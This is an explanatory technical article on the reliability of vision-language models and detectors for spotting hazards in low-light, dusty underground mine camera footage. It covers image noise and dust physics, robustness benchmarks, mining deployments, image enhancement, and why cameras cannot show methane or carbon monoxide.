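# Reliability of vision-language models for reading hazards in low-light underground mine scenes, and how to test it before deployment

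## Vision-language models and hazard monitoring underground

A vision-language model (VLM) processes images and text together. It can describe a scene, answer questions about it or locate a named object. Mining companies have begun to use VLMs on footage from underground cameras to spot hazards and unsafe behaviour that an operator watching many screens may overlook.

In underground mines, darkness, dust, glare and obstructing machinery all remove information from camera images. A false alarm distracts workers and may stop a conveyor, while failing to detect a fire or a person in front of a loader can lead to deaths. How far an operator can rely on a model in these conditions depends partly on the type of model, because products sold under the same name work in quite different ways.

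### From pixels to words

The first part of the model, the image encoder, cuts each camera frame into small square patches of pixels. A frame of 1280 by 720 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares gives 3,600 patches, though many models shrink the frame first and so use fewer. The encoder turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds a code for the patch's position. Further layers then update every vector with information from the others, so the vector for a patch of orange cloth comes to include information about the helmet above it and the machine beside it.

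This process handles small figures poorly. A miner far down a roadway who appears 40 pixels high and 16 wide covers the area of two or three patches. If the model halves the frame's height and width before dividing it into patches, the same miner covers less than one.

A small connecting network converts the patch vectors into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model receives them along with the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image I and a question q, the probability of an answer consisting of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is

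P(w₁, …, wₙ | I, q) = P(w₁ | I, q) × P(w₂ | w₁, I, q) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, I, q)

Each token therefore depends on the image, the question and the words already generated. The dependence on earlier words can cause errors. After "The miner is wearing", the words "a helmet" are a likely continuation in almost any text about mines, whether or not the image patches show one. Grounding is the link between a statement and the part of the image that supports it, and a hallucination is a statement that the image does not support.

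### Chat models, prompted detectors and models trained on mine footage

General VLMs are chat-style models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Their developers train them on broad data and do not adapt them to mines. An operator can ask them anything, including questions nobody foresaw when the camera was installed. They answer in free text, which somebody still has to read to decide whether to raise an alert, and long answers are slow to generate. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed small VLMs on short segments of mine video in *MonitorVLM-v2*. Models that wrote out their reasoning took 3.82 to 6.41 seconds per segment, while models that answered with a single token took 0.15 to 0.39 seconds.

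An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes or masks around whatever a text prompt names. It builds on training with very large collections of captioned pictures, which brings the vectors for an image and its description close together. The detector compares the vector for a prompt such as "miner" with the vectors for different regions of the frame, and outputs a box wherever the match scores above a threshold. Essien and Frimpong (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors*, tested Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT, OWLv2 and YOLO-World on pictures from underground coal mines. They ran all four detectors zero-shot (without training on examples of the task), using the prompts "person", "worker", "miner" and "coal miner". The best threshold on their validation images ranged from 0.10 for YOLO-World to 0.34 for Grounding DINO, so a score of 0.3 does not mean the same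 thing for every detector.

Researchers or vendors have fine-tuned other VLMs on mine footage. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples from the task or the site. It is meant to reduce distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. In *MonitorVLM*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 9,255 examples covering 40 mining safety rules and ran it offline on recorded video. For the second version, the team used footage from one underground mine, where trained inspectors labelled the violations. This version outputs a code for one of 35 safety regulations, or a code for no violation, instead of writing sentences as the first did. That makes it fast and easy to audit, but it cannot report a hazard outside the list.

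Conventional object detectors have the same limit, but more strictly. The most common family in mining research is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. The public coal-mine dataset that Essien and Frimpong used has five labels: coal miner, safety helmet, gripper, drill pipe and chuck. A YOLO model trained on it can output only those five labels. To add smoke, someone has to collect and label images of smoke and retrain the model.

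YOLO models are faster than prompted detectors and, given enough local examples, detect objects better. In the benchmark, the fine-tuned YOLO models found far more of the miners and took under 2 milliseconds per image, against 12 to 425 for the prompted detectors on the same graphics hardware, although the two timing procedures differed. Despite its name, YOLO-World is an open-vocabulary detector, and "fine-tuned" in a paper's title may refer to a YOLO model that processes no text.

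Working systems often combine the types. In MonitorVLM-v2, a YOLO model checks each video stream for people once a second and discards every frame in which it finds none. When it finds someone, the VLM receives three frames from a three-second window. This saves a great deal of computing, but the VLM never receives frames of a miner whom the YOLO model misses or of a fire in an empty roadway.

### Cameras and the instruments already in place

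Distance is one reason to put cameras underground. Wang Yingqi's report in the Shandong newspaper Dazhong Daily (大众日报), *工业大省有“模”力｜全国200多家企业请这个AI下井干活* (2026), describes the route to the coal face at the Xinglongzhuang mine as a cage ride down to 840 metres, then 1,300 metres by electric locomotive, 700 metres by chairlift and 800 metres on foot. Miners there mostly work alone.

Most of the footage in this field comes from fixed cameras over conveyors, junctions and working areas. The background in each view stays the same, which makes it easier to adapt a model to that view. Cameras on haulage trucks and loaders have to detect people in the vehicle's path while the lights, the background and the camera itself all move, and a warning has to come within a second or so to be useful. Rescuers and robots carry cameras into places that an accident may have changed beyond recognition, where footage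 from normal operation is of little use. *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such robot, the wheeled-legged Lynx M20 from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics. It combines large language models with a dual-spectrum camera pod (typically a visible-light and a thermal camera) and took part in a rescue drill in a mine tunnel in Zhejiang in May 2026.

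Mines already have other instruments for many of the dangers that a VLM might be asked about:

- Methane sensors measure the concentration of the gas at fixed points and on machines, and can trip an alarm or cut the electrical power above a set limit. Carbon monoxide sensors give early warning that coal is heating or burning. Both gases are invisible to an ordinary camera.
- Proximity detection commonly works by a magnetic field around a machine. A tag on the miner measures the strength of the field, and the system warns the driver or stops the machine when the miner comes too close. It does not need light.
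- Personnel tracking uses tags, often in the cap lamp, and readers along the roadways. It tells the surface who is in which zone, though seldom exactly where.
- Ground monitoring relies on gauges that measure movement in the rock, load cells on the roof supports, and geophones that pick up small fractures.

Each of these measures one quantity and works as well in darkness as in light. Some feed automatic controls. In *AI+煤矿，一线大家谈* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), Li Rui, a deputy general manager at the Xinjing mine, describes software that analyses gas data to adjust the order of work, and equipment monitoring that triggers an alarm and a shutdown when a reading passes its limit. Many countries legally require gas monitoring regardless of what cameras a mine installs.

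Cameras are most useful where no such instrument exists, for example to spot a missing helmet or a lump of rock on a belt. They can also check that people have done protective work properly. At Lilou, a coal mine in Shandong nearly 1,000 metres deep, workers drill holes to relieve pressure in the rock before it can burst. A video system there tracks the position of the drill, the depth of the hole and where the workers grip the rods. It checks whether the job meets the standard, but does not monitor the state of the rock. According to 大众日报, the system has cut manual checking by 80%.

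### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a set of test images shows ten miners and a detector draws twelve boxes. Eight boxes each match a different miner, and four match nobody.

Recall is the share of real miners that the detector found, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Precision is the share of boxes that were correct, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.73 here. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a detector can raise its score by cutting false boxes while missing more people, which is usually a bad tradeoff for a safety system.

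Measuring the false-alarm rate requires samples that contain no hazard. If the test also included 50 images of empty roadway, and three of the four wrong boxes each fell in a different one of those images, the false-alarm rate would be 3 out of 50, or 6%. Essien and Frimpong excluded every image without a labelled miner, so their benchmark gives precision but not a false-alarm rate for empty scenes.

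Whether a predicted box "matches" a miner is a matter of convention. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 10 pixels to the right, they share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000, giving an IoU of 0.60. Essien and Frimpong, like many others, accept a match at 0.50 or above, so this one counts. If the shift were 20 pixels instead, the IoU would be 0.33. The detector would then be scored as having missed the miner and produced a false detection, even though an operator would see a box covering about half of the miner.

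### Present use

Much of the documented activity is in China, where it has strong official backing. In *关于推进“人工智能+”能源高质量发展的实施意见* (2025), the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration (国家发展改革委、国家能源局) set a target of more than five specialised large models in deep use across power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. On 10 August 2026 they published a five-year plan for the coal industry, *煤炭工业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which calls for large models specific to coal, pilot mines, robots in dangerous jobs, and AI in safety management and other areas. Mines classed as intelligent are to supply 75% of national coal capacity by 2030. The share already exceeds 65%, according to *2030年，我国智能化煤矿产能比例将达75%* (刘, 2026).

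That percentage covers automated cutting, driverless trucks and much else, so it is weak evidence of how many mines run a VLM. The plan also lists large models for mine safety among the technologies still to be developed. It sets no error rate for them, but it provides for a standards committee and for methods of assessing intelligent systems in routine operation.

Outside China, published deployments are harder to find. India's Coal Ministry lists operator fatigue monitoring, proximity warning, 360-degree cameras and automatic fire detection among the safety features at state-owned Coal India, according to IANS's *Coal India makes radical shift to smart mining operations* (2026). The company runs both open-cast and underground mines, and none of these features requires a language model.

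MonitorVLM-v2 had the best-documented underground trial of a VLM, which ran for four months on ten fixed cameras in a working mine. A person confirmed every output before it went on record. The system found 89 confirmed violations and the mine's routine inspection found 32, including 25 that both found. Part of the gap arose because the inspectors covered 18 hours a day and the system covered 24. Only the manual inspection found the other seven, and the count excludes any violations that both methods missed. The trial also suggests that violations are rare. The ten cameras supplied 864,000 frames a day for screening, and the two methods together found fewer than one confirmed violation a day.

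The largest claim comes from Shandong Energy, a state-owned group with nearly 80 coal mines, and Yunding Technology, which develops its mining model. They launched the model with Huawei in July 2023. According to company figures printed in 大众日报 in October 2026, the system analyses footage from more than 10,000 underground cameras, and its recognition accuracy exceeds 98% "in relevant scenes". Three days later, 半岛都市报's promotional post *山东AI不追风口追车间* (2026) repeated the 98% figure without that qualifier.

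Neither version comes with a test set, a list of the scenes, a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, so a useless system can score high where hazards are rare. If 10 clips in 1,000 show a hazard, software that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. It is also unclear how much of the 98% concerns VLMs. The companies describe a family of models for vision, prediction, language and combinations of these, and an ordinary detector can handle the conveyor tasks at Xinglongzhuang, such as spotting piled-up coal or foreign objects. Neither account mentions an outside tester, and Yunding is itself a listed subsidiary of Shandong Energy, according to 经济观察报's *云鼎大模型｜山东人工智能垂域大模型之云屯星聚* (2026).

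Serious faults and accidents are rare, so there are few pictures of them to learn from. The companies' training method is a reasonable response to this shortage. Yunding's engineers first train the model on normal conditions in a given scene and then have it flag departures from them. A likely drawback is that the model can also flag harmless changes, such as a newly parked machine, and miss hazards that look like normal conditions.

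People who work with these systems describe them more cautiously than the publicity does. The Huayang group's No. 2 mine has used AI video monitoring for three years. On 3 June 2026 the system detected a foreign object 520 metres along a main conveyor, and the control room telephoned the belt crew, according to 华阳新材料集团's *智能“工友”当上安全“哨兵”丨巷道“AI”眼* (2026). Zhang Qinpeng, who leads the intelligent-systems team in the mine's electromechanical department, told 每日新闻摘录 that month that the core algorithms are poorly adapted to complex conditions and prone to both false alarms and misses.

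## How darkness, dust and glare change the image and the model's reading of it

A VLM's answer about a mine scene depends on how much light reached the lens, what the camera stored and what the image encoder kept. Later steps cannot restore information that an earlier one lost. The model can also make errors when the person or object is still in the picture, because the picture looks unlike its training data. Training on local footage can reduce these errors, but preventing information loss requires better lighting, less dust or a different sensor.

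### Noise, blur and glare

Photons reach a camera at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average collects a few more in one frame and a few less in the next, with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average signal divided by this random variation:

SNR = N / √N = √N

A pixel's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 2 when it collects 4 photons instead of 100. Its brightness then typically varies by about half its average value, even when nothing in the scene moves.

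The camera's electronics add read noise. If its standard deviation is r, in the same units as the photon count N, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). With r = 3, the ratio falls from 10 to 9.6 for the bright pixel and from 2 to 1.1 for the dark one.

Noise hides small objects first. Suppose a miner's clothing reflects 20% less light than the wall behind, and the wall yields 4 photons per pixel. The miner then yields 3.2, and the difference of 0.8 is much smaller than the random variation in a single pixel. Averaging over 100 pixels of miner and 100 of wall reduces the variation to about 0.27, so the miner stands out. A distant miner who covers only 10 pixels does not stand out, because the variation is still about 0.85, slightly more than the difference.

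Cameras can gather more light by keeping the shutter open longer, but this blurs moving objects. During an exposure of 1/25 of a second, a person crossing the view at 1.5 metres per second moves 6 centimetres. If a miner 1.75 metres tall appears 80 pixels high, the blur is almost 3 pixels wide, enough to hide a chin strap. The camera can instead raise its gain, but that amplifies the noise along with the signal.

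When a cap lamp points at the camera, the pixels it hits reach their maximum value and record no further detail. Light scattered inside the lens spreads the glow over neighbouring pixels. This effect, called bloom, can cover the wearer's face and helmet. Automatic exposure may then darken the rest of the frame. *Task-Aware Low-Light Image Enhancement Method for Underground Coal Mine Monitoring* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists cap lamps, reflective vests and metal equipment as common sources of strong highlights in frames that are otherwise too dark.

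Finally, the recorder compresses the video. Compression discards fine, low-contrast detail, which viewers of ordinary video seldom miss. But in a dark frame, a miner may differ from the wall by only a few brightness levels. Noise makes this worse, because it changes in every frame and uses up data that could have described the scene.

### Dust and the lamp beside the camera

Dust and water mist block part of the light from the scene and add scattered light of their own. The standard formula comes from research on atmospheric haze:

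I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

- I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel.
- J is the brightness that it would record in clear air.
- A is the brightness of the illuminated dust, as it would appear if the dust hid everything behind it.
- t is the transmission, the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the dust removes light per metre.
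- d is the distance from the surface to the camera in metres.

With β = 0.2 per metre and a miner 10 metres away, t is exp(−2), or 0.135. The dust adds the same amount of light in front of the miner as in front of the wall just behind, so the added light cancels out when we subtract one brightness from the other, and the difference between them is multiplied by t. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a difference in brightness of 0.5 falls to about 0.07 at 10 metres and 0.009 at 20 metres.

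Noise then makes the remaining contrast harder to detect. If full brightness corresponds to 100 photons, a contrast of 0.07 is 7 photons. The random variation in a pixel of half brightness is also about 7 photons, so the miner's outline is no stronger than the noise in a single pixel.

The formula assumes even light along the whole line of sight, as in daylight fog. A lamp mounted beside the camera breaks this assumption. Its light crosses the dust on the way out and again on the way back. In the example, only exp(−4), or 1.8%, of the light survives the round trip, even before counting how the beam spreads with distance. The dust closest to the lens gets the most light and scatters much of it straight back. This creates a bright veil in front of a dark background, and a stronger lamp brightens the veil as well as the miner. Moving the lamp away from the lens usually helps more. We therefore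 learn little about cameras on loaders and helmets from tests that add haze with the standard formula.

### Small figures after resizing

Shrinking the frame before encoding removes detail even from a clear image. If the software scales a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 224, a common input size for older image encoders, a miner 80 pixels tall shrinks to 14 pixels, the height of a single patch in many encoders.

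Current models mostly avoid such severe shrinking. Some accept larger images, and at a width of 448 pixels the same miner is 28 pixels tall. Others cut the frame into tiles, encode each at or near full resolution and add a small version of the whole frame for context. Higher resolution requires more computation. With 14-pixel patches, the full 1,280 by 720 frame produces about 4,600 patches, compared with 144 for the version 224 pixels wide. An operator who runs many cameras on limited hardware therefore has a reason to choose the smaller input, and should find out which size a product uses.

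Larger inputs and tiles preserve the detail in the stored frame, but they do not remove noise, motion blur, dust or compression artifacts.

### Tests on dark images

Researchers usually measure these effects by taking good images, degrading them by a known amount and asking the same questions again. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) did this for darkness, using about 9,400 questions on views from 52 scanned indoor scenes, mostly homes. The questions cover the type of room, what it is suitable for, which objects are present, their colour and which is closest. Models choose from a fixed list of answers.

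The five levels of darkness cut the light to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, 1/181 and 1/512 of the original. At each level the team made two versions, one only dimmed and one dimmed with sensor noise added. The noise consisted of photon noise, read noise, bands along the rows of the sensor, and rounding error. The versions with noise were much more realistic than the ones that were only dimmed when the team compared them with real pairs of bright and dark photographs.

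Accuracy fell in both versions, and fell further with noise. Dimming alone loses information because a stored image has only 256 brightness levels. At 1/512 of the light, with the usual encoding, a white surface drops from 255 to about 15, and all darker tones must share the levels below that.

At the two darkest levels, many open models scored between 30% and 35%, about the 33% expected from random choice. Some did worse than GPT-4 answering the same questions without any image. The team examined one model closely, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and most of its errors on object questions at the darkest level were misses. It failed to report 89% of the objects that were present and wrongly reported 5% of those that were absent. It also answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for 15%. A model that behaves this way underground would be of little use for checking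 whether someone is wearing an orange vest.

Darkness affects stronger models less. In a separate test with open-ended questions about indoor scenes, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% on the original images to 66.8% at the fourth level of darkness, while people's fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. One likely reason is that a model receives pixel values as numbers, so it can use differences too faint to see on a screen. It can also guess from what homes usually contain, which would help much less after a roof fall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current general VLMs may well do better. The result suggests that an operator looking at the raw frame may see less than the model does and cannot always tell whether the model is right.

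### Tests on fog, blur and smoke

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) used the scattering formula to add fog to 1,000 ordinary photographs. They marked one object in each photograph with a red box and asked five small VLMs to identify it from four options, so guessing would score 25%. They expressed fog density as visibility, V = 3.912/β, the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. The earlier example of β = 0.2 corresponds to a visibility of about 20 metres.

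| Accuracy by visibility | Clear | 62.5 m | 31.3 m | 15.6 m | 7.8 m | 3.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 97% | 92% | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 95% | 89% | 67% | 31% | 24% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 86% | 81% | 54% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 94% | 87% | 68% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 97% | 93% | 74% | 41% | 31% |

Accuracy hardly changed until visibility dropped below about 60 metres, then fell sharply. Each of the five models fell halfway from its clear-image accuracy to chance at a visibility between 12 and 16 metres. These distances are approximate because another model estimated the depth of each scene from a single photograph. The images were at most 448 pixels on a side, and the test added neither darkness nor sensor noise. In a mine, where darkness and sensor noise accompany poor visibility, accuracy could start to fall sharply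 at a higher visibility.

The study also shows a weakness in standard robustness tests, many of which use ImageNet-C, a set of image corruptions graded from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya calculated that its mildest fog grade corresponds to a typical visibility of 110 metres and its worst to 55 metres. None of the five models lost more than 5 percentage points at any grade. A supplier could therefore accurately report that a model withstands "severity 5" fog even though it fails completely when visibility is 8 metres.

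In the densest fog, three of the models almost always answered "no" when asked whether the boxed object was, for example, a car, even when it was one. This matches the misses in DarkQA. If the same happens underground, the question "Is there a person in the roadway?" will tend to get a "no" when visibility is too poor for anyone to tell.

Other distortions vary widely in their effect, and their ranking is not what a person would expect. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 133 combinations of distortion and strength. On 869 general questions about images, nine of the models lost an average of only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy when the pictures became much darker, but 8.1 points under a mild "glass blur", which shuffles neighbouring pixels. Strong photon noise lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points, depending on the model family, and strong motion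 blur lowered it by 7 points in the InternVL models. The worst distortion, an artificial resampling of the image, lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points at full strength. Strong JPEG compression lowered it by less than 1 point in the two families with detailed results, but those pictures were well lit, and compression does more harm where contrast is already low.

The small loss from darkening is consistent with DarkQA. Moderately darkening a well-exposed picture lowers the pixel values but keeps most of the differences between them, whereas a camera in a dark roadway may never have recorded those differences.

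The explanations for these measured drops are mostly conjecture. Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling and glass blur disturb the pixel patterns within each patch, so the patches no longer match what the encoder learned. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes that processing an image at several scales partly compensates for blur, and that encoders with a fixed resolution lose fine detail more easily. It also describes Bao and colleagues' finding that CLIP encoders, which are trained to match images with captions, produce more similar vectors as images get worse, both within and between categories. This could make it harder for a prompted detector to tell "miner" from "rock", but the finding alone does not establish that.

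A good score on blurred images can also mislead. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and tracked whether each answer changed. The strongest blur cut the accuracy of three VLMs by 12 to 28 percentage points, but many answers never changed, and most of those were correct. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. Either those questions needed only coarse visual detail, or the model could guess the answer from the wording and general knowledge. A mine test made up of such questions would overstate how much the model uses the image.

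Haze may reduce a model's ability to locate objects less than its ability to name them. *HorusEye* (2026) measured the overlap (IoU) between predicted and true boxes in emergency images. Gemini's mean IoU was 0.638 on clean images, 0.573 in fog and 0.568 in smoke. Qwen2-VL's was 0.589, 0.575 and 0.547 in the same conditions. These averages do not show how many objects fell below the 0.50 needed for a match, and without a visibility in metres we cannot compare this smoke with smoke in a mine.

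*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) applied low light, motion blur and occlusion to images and examined segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel to a category. Measured segmentation quality fell moderately, but the results often still looked plausible. An operator who judges a system by whether its coloured outlines look sensible could easily miss the decline.

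### Unfamiliar images

Distribution shift can reduce accuracy even when the image loses no information. When Saxena and colleagues turned pictures upside down, which keeps every pixel, accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points. Some of this loss is legitimate, since the correct answer to a question about what is on top or what is red may have changed. But both changes reduced accuracy far more than strong darkening did, most likely because such pictures were rare in the models' training data.

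The same problem appeared earlier in systems for street scenes. *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) reported that the large labelled datasets of the time contained few or no night images, and that models trained on them did poorly at night. It introduced 4,297 labelled night images to address this. General VLMs are trained on much larger and more varied collections, but photographs of a coal face lit by cap lamps probably make up a tiny part of them, and photographs of a mine roadway after an explosion an even smaller part.

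Unfamiliar work can affect a model's reading of a scene as much as unfamiliar lighting does. *EgoCross* (2025) tested models on video filmed from the wearer's point of view. For finding when an action takes place, the score was 92.31% on everyday activities such as cooking and cleaning, but 34.13% on surgery, industry and extreme sports. The researchers matched the two sets of questions by type, but the questions were different, so unfamiliarity may not explain the entire gap. Still, a model that can follow household video may not be able to follow roof bolting.

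Distribution shift also makes it harder for models to read images from thermal cameras, the most obvious solution to darkness because they record heat and need no lamp. In *HorusEye*, Gemini's mean IoU fell from 0.638 on clean images to 0.397 on thermal ones, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 0.589 to 0.214. Thermal images also lack colour and much surface texture, which probably contributes to the drop. A mine that adds thermal cameras should expect to adapt the model to them, or at least to test it on them separately.

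### Brightening the image

Many systems try to repair the frame before passing it on. Zero-DCE, a small neural network that several mining studies build on, brightens each pixel along a curve:

new value = x + a × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the original brightness between 0 and 1, and a is a setting between −1 and 1 that the network chooses for each pixel. With a = 1, a dark pixel of 0.10 becomes 0.19. If noise has raised a neighbouring pixel to 0.12, that pixel becomes 0.23. The gap grows from 0.02 to almost 0.04, so the noise nearly doubles along with the signal.

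Brightening can still help because it makes the frame look more like the brighter images the detector or VLM learned from. But it cannot recover detail the camera did not record: if a helmet and the wall behind it have the same stored value over a whole area, no brightness curve can separate them.

Some enhancers also generate missing detail. *Research on Underground Coal Mine Object Detection Based on Image Enhancement* (Yu, 2026) combines Zero-DCE with SRGAN, a network that reconstructs sharp edges and textures lost to blur, dust and compression. Yu reports notable gains in detection, but warns that enhancement designed without considering the detector can add artefacts or weaken the objects the detector should find. Generated detail is a further risk in a safety system because the network adds what similar images usually contain. It may turn a smudge into a helmet rim because most heads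 in its training images had helmets. The same caution applies to the super-resolution that Wu and colleagues tried in MonitorVLM.

The most direct mining evidence for enhancement comes from Yan and colleagues. They modified Zero-DCE to adjust only brightness and leave colour alone, to concentrate on dark areas rather than lamps and reflections, and to favour detail visible at several scales over isolated specks of noise. They then connected it to a YOLO detector already fine-tuned to find miners. During training the detector stayed fixed, and the enhancer learned to minimise

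total loss = 0.3 × detection loss + 0.8 × enhancement loss

The first term penalises failures to detect or correctly locate miners, and the second penalises poor exposure, unnatural colour and uneven brightness. When the team raised the detection weight to 0.4 or more, the images began to look less natural.

The images came from a public dataset of underground drilling, most of it shot under strong industrial lighting. The team selected 3,750 pictures with miners, artificially darkened 1,500 of them and added noise. They held back 375 for testing, including about 150 of the darkened ones.

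| Enhancement before the YOLO detector | Precision | Recall | mAP at IoU 0.50 | mAP at IoU 0.50 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.969 | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.795 |
| Modified enhancer | 0.977 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.839 |
| Modified enhancer trained with the detector | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.861 |

Mean average precision (mAP) summarises precision across all levels of recall, and the last column averages it over increasingly strict overlap requirements. The important change for safety is the rise in recall, which cut the miss rate from 10.0% to 4.4%. A little under half of that improvement came from training the enhancer with the detector. That version found more miners than the other despite scoring slightly worse on one of two measures of visual quality, so making an image look better does not necessarily make it more useful for detection. Enhancement took about 3 milliseconds per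 image on a data-centre graphics card.

The study's baseline is unclear. The researchers describe it in the text as the original images without enhancement, but label it Zero-DCE in the results table. If the label is correct, the study shows that the new enhancer beats an older one, but not that enhancement beats leaving the image alone. The study also provides little evidence about dust, because the researchers mention coal-dust haze as a motive but describe only darkening and noise when they explain how the images were degraded. They acknowledge that their brightness thresholds suit one site and that they did not check for flicker in video.

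An enhancer that improves a YOLO detector's results may not improve a VLM's. When Park and colleagues ran their dark, noisy images through an enhancer called DarkIR before giving them to VLMs, accuracy rose at the two darkest levels and fell at the three milder ones. Light in a mine can change within seconds as vehicles and lamps pass, so an enhancer that is always on may raise accuracy in one frame and lower it in the next. Operators should compare results with and without the enhancer at each level of brightness they expect.

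Tests on real dark footage can leave out the hardest frames. For *DIS-Mine*, Jewel, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2024) filmed in an experimental mine in Missouri and brightened the images before outlining people, equipment and roadways. They report an F1 score of 86% and describe the method as working even in complete darkness. But while preparing the dataset they removed extremely dark frames, frames blurred by fast movement, and frames in which distant objects were indistinguishable. This is common practice because people can't label objects they can't see, but the score therefore excludes many of the conditions in which a rescue team would most need the system.

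Adapting the model may help more than improving the image. *Scene Understanding System of Underground Pipeline Corridors Under Characteristic Degradation Conditions* (2025) tried both for underground utility tunnels. Zero-DCE amplified noise in the shadows and weakened small objects, so the researchers added components to compensate. The improved recognition system gained almost 1% in accuracy. Fine-tuning a VLM on images from the tunnels raised its accuracy and recall by more than 70% over the untuned model. The two figures come from different tasks, and part of the larger gain probably reflects the model learning the inspectors' standard phrasing rather than recognizing more in dark images.

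## What a camera can show of gas, smoke, dust and ground failure

An ordinary camera cannot show methane or carbon monoxide, even in a sharp, well-lit picture, because these gases don't emit, block or scatter visible light and leave no visible traces. It can show flames, smoke and fallen rock directly, and some other hazards through the traces they leave. For example, a roof under pressure may bend the steel plates on its bolts or fill the protective mesh with small stones before it comes down.

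| Hazard | What an ordinary camera can record | What the picture leaves open | Instruments that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, carbon monoxide | Nothing | Whether there is any gas | Gas sensors |
| Fire | Flames, glow, and smoke once there is enough of it | Heating inside coal or a machine; whether a thin haze is smoke | Carbon monoxide sensors, thermal cameras |
| Airborne dust | The position and extent of a visible plume | Concentration; the share of particles fine enough to reach the lungs | Dust monitors |
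| Roof or wall failure | Fallen rock, open cracks, damaged supports | Movements of a few millimetres; stress in the rock | Movement gauges, load cells, geophones, laser scanners |

### Why "no gas seen" means nothing

Methane and carbon monoxide absorb infrared radiation at wavelengths far longer than an ordinary camera detects, so a roadway with 6% methane, enough to explode, looks the same as one with fresh air.

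Suppose someone asks a VLM whether there is gas in a frame, and it answers "no". Bayes' rule gives the effect of that answer on the odds of gas:

odds after the answer = odds before × P("no" | gas) / P("no" | no gas)

The frames with and without gas look the same, so the model answers "no" equally often for both. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so a "no" does not change the odds that gas is present. By contrast, suppose a gas sensor misses 2% of dangerous concentrations and correctly gives no alarm in 99% of safe air. The absence of an alarm then multiplies the odds of dangerous gas by 0.02 / 0.99, which cuts them to about a fiftieth of their previous value.

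Because dangerous concentrations are rare, a model that always answered "no" would still score high on accuracy.

A picture can still contain clues about gas, such as a torn ventilation curtain, a stopped fan, a miner slumped on the floor or a handheld detector with its display facing the camera. A VLM's report is useful if it names the clue, but the number on the detector's display is the sensor's measurement.

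US coal mines must regularly monitor methane near the working face, where concentrations are usually highest, according to NIOSH, the national research institute for occupational safety. NIOSH has studied instruments that measure the heat from burning a little of the gas on a catalyst, and others that measure how much infrared radiation the gas absorbs.

### Infrared gas cameras

Infrared absorption can also produce a picture. A gas camera admits only a narrow band of wavelengths that the target gas absorbs. Every surface emits infrared radiation according to its temperature. Gas in front of a wall absorbs some of the wall's radiation and emits some of its own, so the plume looks darker or brighter than the wall around it. In simplified form:

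difference in signal = (1 − t) × (B_gas − B_wall)

Here t is the fraction of the wall's radiation that passes through the gas. B_gas and B_wall are the radiation an ideal emitter would give off in this band at the temperatures of the gas and the wall, respectively. If the temperatures are equal, the difference is zero and the gas does not show in the image, however much of it there is. This is a serious drawback underground, because the air and rock in a ventilated roadway are often at nearly the same temperature.

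The picture also cannot give the concentration at any one point, because t depends on the concentration multiplied by the depth of the gas along the line of sight. Zeng and Morris (2020), in *Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging*, therefore express a camera's limit for a single pixel in parts per million times metres. Methane at 5%, about the lowest concentration that can explode, gives 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 ppm-metres in a pocket 20 centimetres deep. Methane at a harmless 0.2% gives the same value across a roadway 5 metres wide, so the camera would show the two alike.

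The US protocol for finding leaks in industrial equipment, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 60*, requires that these cameras be able to show methane escaping at 19 grams per hour, roughly half a litre a minute, from 2 metres away. The test allows a temperature difference of 5 °C and wind of about 1 metre per second or less. The protocol advises surveyors to avoid steam, fog, mist and high concentrations of particles, which are all common near a coal face. It does not cover measuring how fast gas escapes.

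The operator's skill matters too. *OGI Efficacy*, from METEC, a methane test centre at Colorado State University, notes that experienced surveyors seem to view equipment from several angles when the background makes a leak hard to see, which a fixed camera cannot do.

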